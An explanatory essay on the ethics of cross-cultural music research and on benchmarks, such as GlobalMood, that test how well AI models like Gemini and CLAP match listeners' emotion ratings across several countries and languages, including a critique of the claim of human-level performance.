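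Some of these recommendations are hard to follow. In their 2023 chapter, Savage, Jacoby, Margulis and their co-authors note that some societies and disciplines value a consultant's fee far more than co-authorship, while others value co-authorship far more. In some communities it may be improper to discuss such rewards openly. Local collaborators are not always insiders, and Savage and colleagues warn against studying lower-caste musicians only through higher-caste colleagues. Broesch and colleagues add that a consent form can alarm people who have only signed papers for legal, political or medical reasons. They suggest discussing the study with the whole community before asking individuals for consent. To return recordings, three of them gave participants memory cards that work in mobile phones.

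Jacoby and his co-authors acknowledge in their 2020 paper that they did not meet their own standard for diversity. They call it "a major limitation" that their workshop consisted predominantly of white men and women from elite Euro-American institutions. Of the twenty authors, one listed an affiliation in Japan, one in Australia and the rest in Europe or North America. They published anyway because they saw merit in sharing their thoughts and stimulating discussion, but they said further conversations with more representative voices were necessary.

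### An anti-colonial critique

Sauvé, Phillips and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Colonial Strategies in Cross-cultural Music Science Research*, begin with the 2020 paper and a 2021 follow-up by Savage and others, then widen their criticism to scientific approaches that support assimilation, "extractivism" (taking data from a community without benefiting it) and universalism. They argue that hidden cultural biases and "pure positivist approaches" can mar music research. Positivism here roughly means trusting measurement to give knowledge that does not depend on who is measuring. In their view, psychologists are only beginning to take seriously what anthropologists and ethnomusicologists have long discussed. Their alternatives include many personal recommendations to researchers and a few systemic changes, with particular attention to community-based research and data sovereignty.

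Broesch and colleagues, who recommend a similar approach, want communities to help design, carry out and present a study, and ideally to lead it. The 2020 paper's advice to integrate "so-called informants" into research teams is weaker, because a team member can still be working on someone else's question. *Indigenous rights-based approaches to decolonising research methodologies in settler colonial contexts* defines data sovereignty as Indigenous people's full control over the collection, ownership and use of information about them.

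The follow-up began as a symposium that Savage, Jacoby and Margulis organised in February 2021. They had learned from the long and sometimes heated discussions at the 2018 workshop that important voices were missing. The symposium brought together 23 researchers and practitioners online, divided roughly equally among musicology, music cognition and other social sciences. Eighteen of them wrote the 2023 chapter, whose fourteen recommendations include recruiting people from diverse communities at every level and stage of a project, holding events in different places and languages, and agreeing early on money, credit and access to data.

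The organisers concede that they broke two of these recommendations, because all three were white and the symposium used only English. They also report that participants discussed the lack of musicians and performers at the meeting.

The critics and the organisers overlap. Hideo Daikoku and Shantala Hegde co-wrote both the critique and the chapter, and the chapter cites an earlier version of the critique. Psyche Loui, who co-edited the book containing the chapter, helped the critics write *An ICMPC-ESCOM 2021 Workshop on Cross-Cultural and Anti-Colonial/Imperial Research* (2022), an account of a workshop they had run.

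The chapter is a real but incomplete improvement on the 2020 paper in representation. More kinds of people contributed, but the same two first authors and one of their earlier co-authors chose the guests and drew the themes from the guests' suggestions. Their own first recommendation is to include diverse people at that stage too.

The chapter only partly resolves the conflict over sharing data. Supporters of open science want researchers to publish their data so that others can check the results, but many minorities are wary of this because of what people have done to them in the name of science. Savage and his co-authors suggest settling the terms during ethics review, and prioritizing the sharing of stimuli, protocols and analysis code when sharing participants' data is more complex. This is sensible, but other researchers could then repeat the experiment without being able to check the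 original analysis. It also relies on university ethics boards, which a critic quoted in the chapter finds "more concerned with protecting the institution than research participants".

About 1,000 of the roughly 6,000 recordings in the Global Jukebox, the chapter's example of an online archive, come from Indigenous groups in North America and Australia. In *The Global Jukebox*, the archive's makers commit to streaming these only with each community's agreement. This effectively gives each community a veto, which is much closer to sovereignty than a promise of consultation. The drawback is that listeners and researchers must wait for slow negotiations with each group.

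The objection to universalism remains unanswered, and a more diverse list of authors would not be enough to answer it. Savage and his co-authors acknowledge the objection but spend the chapter on how to run global comparisons well. One principle of data sovereignty in *Indigenous rights-based approaches* is that analysis within a community takes priority over comparison between communities. A community can agree to comparison, as the Tsimane' Council did when it approved the consonance experiments. But Jacoby's rhythm study set out to compare 39 groups, and it would have been hard to justify if researchers had to put analysis within each community first.

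## Testing AI models against listeners from several countries

Researchers can also have software analyse recordings instead of questioning people, a method called music information retrieval (MIR). In their 2020 paper, Jacoby and colleagues write that MIR captures basic acoustic features such as pitch and loudness, but misses some things that listeners within a culture readily notice, such as ornaments. Software that does capture more complex features often relies on Western music theory, for example on the scale of twelve equal steps. Its developers have often trained it on Western listeners' answers, which serve as ground truth, meaning the human answers that developers use to train or score a model.

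Software trained on one group's answers inherits that group's bias, and an ordinary test will not reveal it. If a company trains a program on songs that American students have labelled "sad", then tests it on more songs labelled by American students, the program may score very well even if Koreans would label the songs quite differently.

Jacoby and colleagues' advice to combine several methods also covers software. They do not suggest testing software against listeners from several countries, but Jacoby's group later did so.

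For *Cross-Cultural Mood Perception in Pop Songs* (2021), Lee, Höger and colleagues had 166 people in Brazil, South Korea and the US rate nine moods in 360 pop songs from the three countries' charts. They compared the ratings with four of Spotify's automatic measures, which they expected to fit American listeners best, but found no detectable difference between the countries. The measures correlated with human ratings at 0.49 to 0.63, whereas ratings from different countries correlated with each other at more than 0.93 on the same four moods. The researchers concluded that such algorithms are not culturally biased, at least for pop music in industrialised societies. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a null result with fewer than 60 raters per country.

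They took most of the nine moods from two existing lists of musical emotions and translated them carefully from English. For example, they replaced the dictionary equivalents of "dreamy" with phrases meaning "like in a dream", because people in the three countries matched those phrases to pictures more consistently. But Korean listeners could still only rate moods that were on an English list.

### Emotion words from the listeners themselves

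Jacoby's group then asked people in Brazil, South Korea and the US to describe songs in their own languages (Celen, van Rijn and colleagues, 2025, *Are Expressions for Music Emotions the Same Across Cultures?*). Other people in each country rated 60 songs on the 50 most emotional of those words, which let the researchers check whether a word and its translation fitted the same songs.

Listeners in different countries often did not apply a word and its dictionary translation to the same songs. The average correlation between ratings of the two words was about 0.6. For the Portuguese *emocionante* and the English "exciting", it was −0.50, so Americans tended to give low "exciting" ratings to the songs that Brazilians rated high on *emocionante*. Noise can't explain this, because ratings of each word were fairly consistent within its own country. A likelier explanation is that *emocionante*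 can also mean "moving". A program that learned "exciting" from Americans and then translated its answers would often mislead Brazilians.

In *GlobalMood*, Lee, Çelen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to a benchmark, a shared test for comparing models. They took songs from YouTube's weekly charts for 2017 to 2023 in 59 countries and removed any that had charted in more than one country. They sampled 20 of the remaining songs per country, 1,180 in all, and cut a 15-second excerpt from each. The 2,519 participants lived in the US, France, Mexico, South Korea and Egypt.

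In the first stage, 778 people supplied emotion words for 200 of the songs in each country. They worked in chains of ten:

1. The first person hears a song and describes its emotion in single words of their own language.
2. The second hears the same song, rates how relevant each word is from 1 to 5, flags unsuitable ones (such as names of genres) and adds new ones.
3. The third sees all the earlier words and does the same, and so on to the tenth.

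The researchers dropped words that more than two people in a chain had flagged. They scored the rest by multiplying how often each word appeared by its average relevance, and kept the top 20 in each language. The Korean list included a word for appealing or pleading that had no counterpart in the other four. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that early participants can influence later ones, and that some of the remaining words, such as the French *étranger* ("foreign" or "strange"), are not clearly emotions.

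In the second stage, another 1,741 people rated how well all 1,180 excerpts conveyed the 20 words in their language. They gave 988,925 ratings, which is only about eight for each pairing of word and excerpt in each language.

### How far the listeners agreed

In all five languages, the words fell into broadly similar groups, one of energetic, positive words and another of calmer words that ranged from "peaceful" to "sad". Lee and colleagues then took six words with direct translations in at least four of the languages and compared the agreement between countries with the consistency of ratings within a country.

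| Word | Correlation between countries | Consistency within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Fun | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Love | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Sad | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Rhythmic | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Happy | 0.37 | 0.45 |

*GlobalMood* stresses the gap for "happy" because many psychologists consider happiness a basic, universal emotion. The evidence for this gap is weak, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.28 to 0.45 between countries and 0.24 to 0.59 within them). Even if two countries agreed perfectly, their noisy averages would correlate at only about 0.45. Dividing the correlation between countries, 0.37, by 0.45 to allow for the noise gives about 0.82, which is fairly strong agreement. *GlobalMood* offers better evidence of shared perception than its emphasis on "happy" suggests.

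A much larger study also found broad agreement. In *Cultural invariance in music-evoked emotions*, Yurdum, Simson and colleagues (2026) asked 124,394 online volunteers in 189 countries how music made them feel. For popular Western music, two countries' average ratings typically correlated at 0.70 for how positive the feeling was and 0.93 for how energetic it was. For songs from mostly small-scale societies, which few of the listeners would have known, both correlations were above 0.9. Samuel Mehr, one of the study's senior authors, also co-wrote the 2020 paper.

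Yurdum and colleagues also report that ratings varied at least ten times as much between individuals within a country as between countries. This ratio captures only part of the difference between countries, because their statistical model gives each country a single adjustment for all songs. The model can detect that one country's listeners give higher ratings overall, but not that listeners in two countries disagree about which songs are sad. The correlations are better evidence about that kind of disagreement.

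Every volunteer took the test in English. The researchers found that the ratings predicted how speakers of other languages, including people in three small-scale societies, judged what the songs were for. The results therefore probably don't just reflect the habits of English-speaking internet users. But a test in English cannot reveal mismatches like the one between "exciting" and *emocionante*. People in different countries may feel much the same about a song but describe it with words that don't translate well, and a model that answers users in their own languages has to get those words right too.

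### What the models scored

Lee and colleagues gave the same task as the human raters to three versions of Google's Gemini, a general-purpose model that accepts audio. Each version received a prompt in the relevant language and rated, for each song and word, how well the song conveyed the emotion on a scale from 1 to 5. They also tested CLAP, an open model that converts sounds and text into lists of numbers, which researchers can compare to measure how closely a word matches a song. They fine-tuned CLAP (trained it further) on 1,000 of the songs and tested it on the other 180.

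| Model (2025) | Average correlation with human ratings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | 0.36 to 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown ten human-rated examples | 0.47 | 0.42 to 0.52 |
| CLAP | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| CLAP, fine-tuned on *GlobalMood* | 0.31 | 0.19 to 0.44 |
| CLAP, fine-tuned on words translated into English | 0.13 | −0.05 to 0.32 |

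Gemini improved with each version. The oldest scored lowest in Korean, at 0.27, and the next reached 0.42 there. Google has since released newer models, but there seem to be no published *GlobalMood* scores for them.

Fine-tuning helped CLAP most in Arabic, where its correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.46. The correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.32 in Spanish and from 0.06 to 0.32 in Korean, but only from 0.07 to 0.17 in French. Lee and colleagues conclude that non-English languages benefited most, but they report that French had the smallest gain of all five languages, including English.

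They attribute the gains to cultural information in the native words, because training on translated words helped little. That is plausible, but the confidence intervals for the two kinds of training overlap. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning mainly taught CLAP what 20 Arabic words mean, since it did badly in every language at first. The translated version is a fair control only if the researchers also tested it with translated words, and they do not say whether they did.

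### The claim of human-level performance

Lee and colleagues write that Gemini 2.5 Pro "already reaches human-level performance" and matches the theoretical upper bound set by agreement among human raters. They plot the split-half reliability of the human ratings as this bound. To calculate it, a researcher splits the raters in half, correlates the two halves' average ratings, and adjusts the correlation upwards because each half is smaller than the full panel. The adjusted figure estimates how well a second panel of the same size would match the first.

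A model can do better than a second panel. The average rating of a song is partly signal, the average that a whole population of such listeners would give, and partly noise that depends on which eight people happened to rate it. Reliability, R, is the signal's share of the variation. A second panel has its own noise, but a perfect model would predict the signal with no noise at all. The expected correlations with the first panel are therefore

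second panel: R

perfect model: √R.

If R is 0.45, as it was for "happy", a second panel would reach about 0.45, a perfect model about 0.67, and a single listener about 0.20.

Gemini's score of 0.50 is far above the expected score of one listener and about equal to that of a second panel of eight, but well below the ceiling. It accounts for a little over half of the variation that a very large panel would reproduce (0.50² ÷ 0.45, or 56%). These figures assume all the words were about as reliable as the six in the table of human agreement. "Human-level" is fair if it means the level of a small panel, but the plotted line is not an upper bound.

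Lee and colleagues also describe Gemini as on a par with specialised software such as Spotify's, which probably understates Gemini's performance. Their 2021 study corrected Spotify's correlations of 0.49 to 0.63 for noise in the human ratings, but the Gemini scores are uncorrected. The same correction would raise a Gemini score of 0.50 to about 0.75, though the two studies used different songs and words.

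### *GlobalMood* and the 2020 advice

The 2020 paper has little documented connection to this work on AI. Lee and colleagues cite it once in *GlobalMood*, in the ethics statement, for the point that cross-cultural research requires sensitivity to diverse ethical considerations, not for its warning about MIR. The 2021 study does not cite it at all. Otherwise, the three are connected because Jacoby worked on all of them and their methods address the same problem. He does not seem to have published an argument in 2025 or 2026 about WEIRD samples in AI evaluation. Others have, including Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, whose *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way* criticises AI developers for unrepresentative data and narrow evaluation.

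*GlobalMood* follows the 2020 advice well in one important respect, since the emotion words came from native speakers and not from researchers. In other respects it falls short:

- **Participants.** The researchers recruited through online panels and grouped people by country and main language. In Jacoby's rhythm study, online groups in different countries were unusually alike, so the panels may understate how much listeners differ. The American participants also came from a different recruitment platform than everyone else.
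- **Rating scale.** *GlobalMood* used five steps instead of the recommended three or four, and its authors report no check that people understood them.
- **Music.** Recent chart hits leave out most ritual, folk and classical music, where ornaments and unfamiliar scales would be most likely to confuse a model.
- **Translation.** GPT-4o translated the instructions. Celen and colleagues had native speakers check their machine translations, but Lee and colleagues mention native speakers only for merging variants of the same word. Full sentences are easier to translate than single emotion words, so this is probably a small problem, but it would have been cheap to avoid.

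The biggest limitation is that only 100 of the 1,180 songs came from the five countries where people rated them. No Nigerian rated a Nigerian song, for example. The benchmark therefore measures how people in five countries respond to the world's chart music, and a model could score well on it but still be wrong about how most of these songs sound to listeners in their home countries.

*UniVerse* (2026) lists *GlobalMood* among music benchmarks that often rely on "culturally bounded taxonomies and lack regional diversity". The criticism about taxonomies is a little unfair, since the *GlobalMood* project collected words in five languages, but the one about regions is reasonable.

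*Voices of Civilizations* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, covers more languages but does not compare models with listeners. It tests audio models with 1,190 multiple-choice questions about 380 recordings in 38 languages. The researchers found that even leading models missed subtle cultural points unless they also had detailed text, and that the models had systematic biases. Language models wrote the background documents from which the researchers drew the questions, so the ground truth began with a model's account of each culture, although people checked each stage.

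### Colours, values and everyday norms

Jacoby and some of the same colleagues have also compared people and models on colour naming. For *Studying the Effect of Globalization on Color Perception* (Niedermann, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), 2,280 speakers of 22 languages named colours from a set of 330. The researchers gave the same task to GPT-4, with each colour written as a numerical code, and to a version of GPT-4 that could see the colours. They treated the models as a stand-in for an extremely globalised person who had read the internet in every language.

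GPT-4 divided up the colours differently depending on the language it answered in, so such exposure had not erased the differences between languages. It tended to use more colour terms in languages in which people also used more, though the correlation was modest (0.39) and based on only 25 groups. GPT-4 also used more terms than people did, including rarer ones such as "maroon" and "burgundy". Niedermann and colleagues admit that they had too few participants from the global South, particularly from Africa and South America.

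In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues, a separate group at Harvard, had already examined which people language models resemble. They gave OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70). Atari and colleagues object to claims that a model performs like "humans" when researchers do not say which humans they mean, though Lee and colleagues do specify whose ratings Gemini matched.

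Newer models still misjudge cultural differences. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find behaviours such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various situations. On average, the models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the answers in a survey of more than 25,000 people. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. Prompts in local languages helped a little.

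*GlobalMood*'s scores do not test this ability directly. Lee and colleagues correlated Gemini's ratings with people's ratings in each language separately. Because listeners in different countries largely agree, a model that ignored culture and only recognised energetic or gloomy music could still score well in all five languages.

A stricter test would check whether the model predicts the difference between two countries' ratings of each song, such as the Egyptian and American ratings. With eight ratings per song, these differences are very noisy. For "happy", the published figures imply a reliability of about 0.13, so even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only about 0.36. Still, 1,180 songs should be enough to distinguish a model that can predict the differences from one that can't.

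### Whether the test format decides the result

Another objection is that a model's apparent cultural leanings may depend on how researchers pose the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave opinion questions to five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, and changed only details such as the order of the answer options. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. In one experiment, GPT-4o's choices favored lives in some countries over others when it had to pick one, but it picked "no preference" every time the researchers offered that option.

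This objection applies only partly to *GlobalMood*. Khan and colleagues asked models for their preferences, and a model may not have stable preferences. Lee and colleagues asked for a judgment about a particular sound and compared it with people's answers to the same question. Their measure is also less sensitive to format, because a correlation stays the same if a new format makes a model rate every song half a point higher.

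It would change if a new format altered which songs the model rated as happier than others. Lee and colleagues tried adding ten examples to the prompt, which barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, but they report no tests with different wordings or scales. Eriksson and colleagues did reword their question and replace its scale with one from 0 to 100, and all four models still underestimated the differences between societies. Researchers could run the same check on *GlobalMood* without new human ratings if they varied only the model's prompt.
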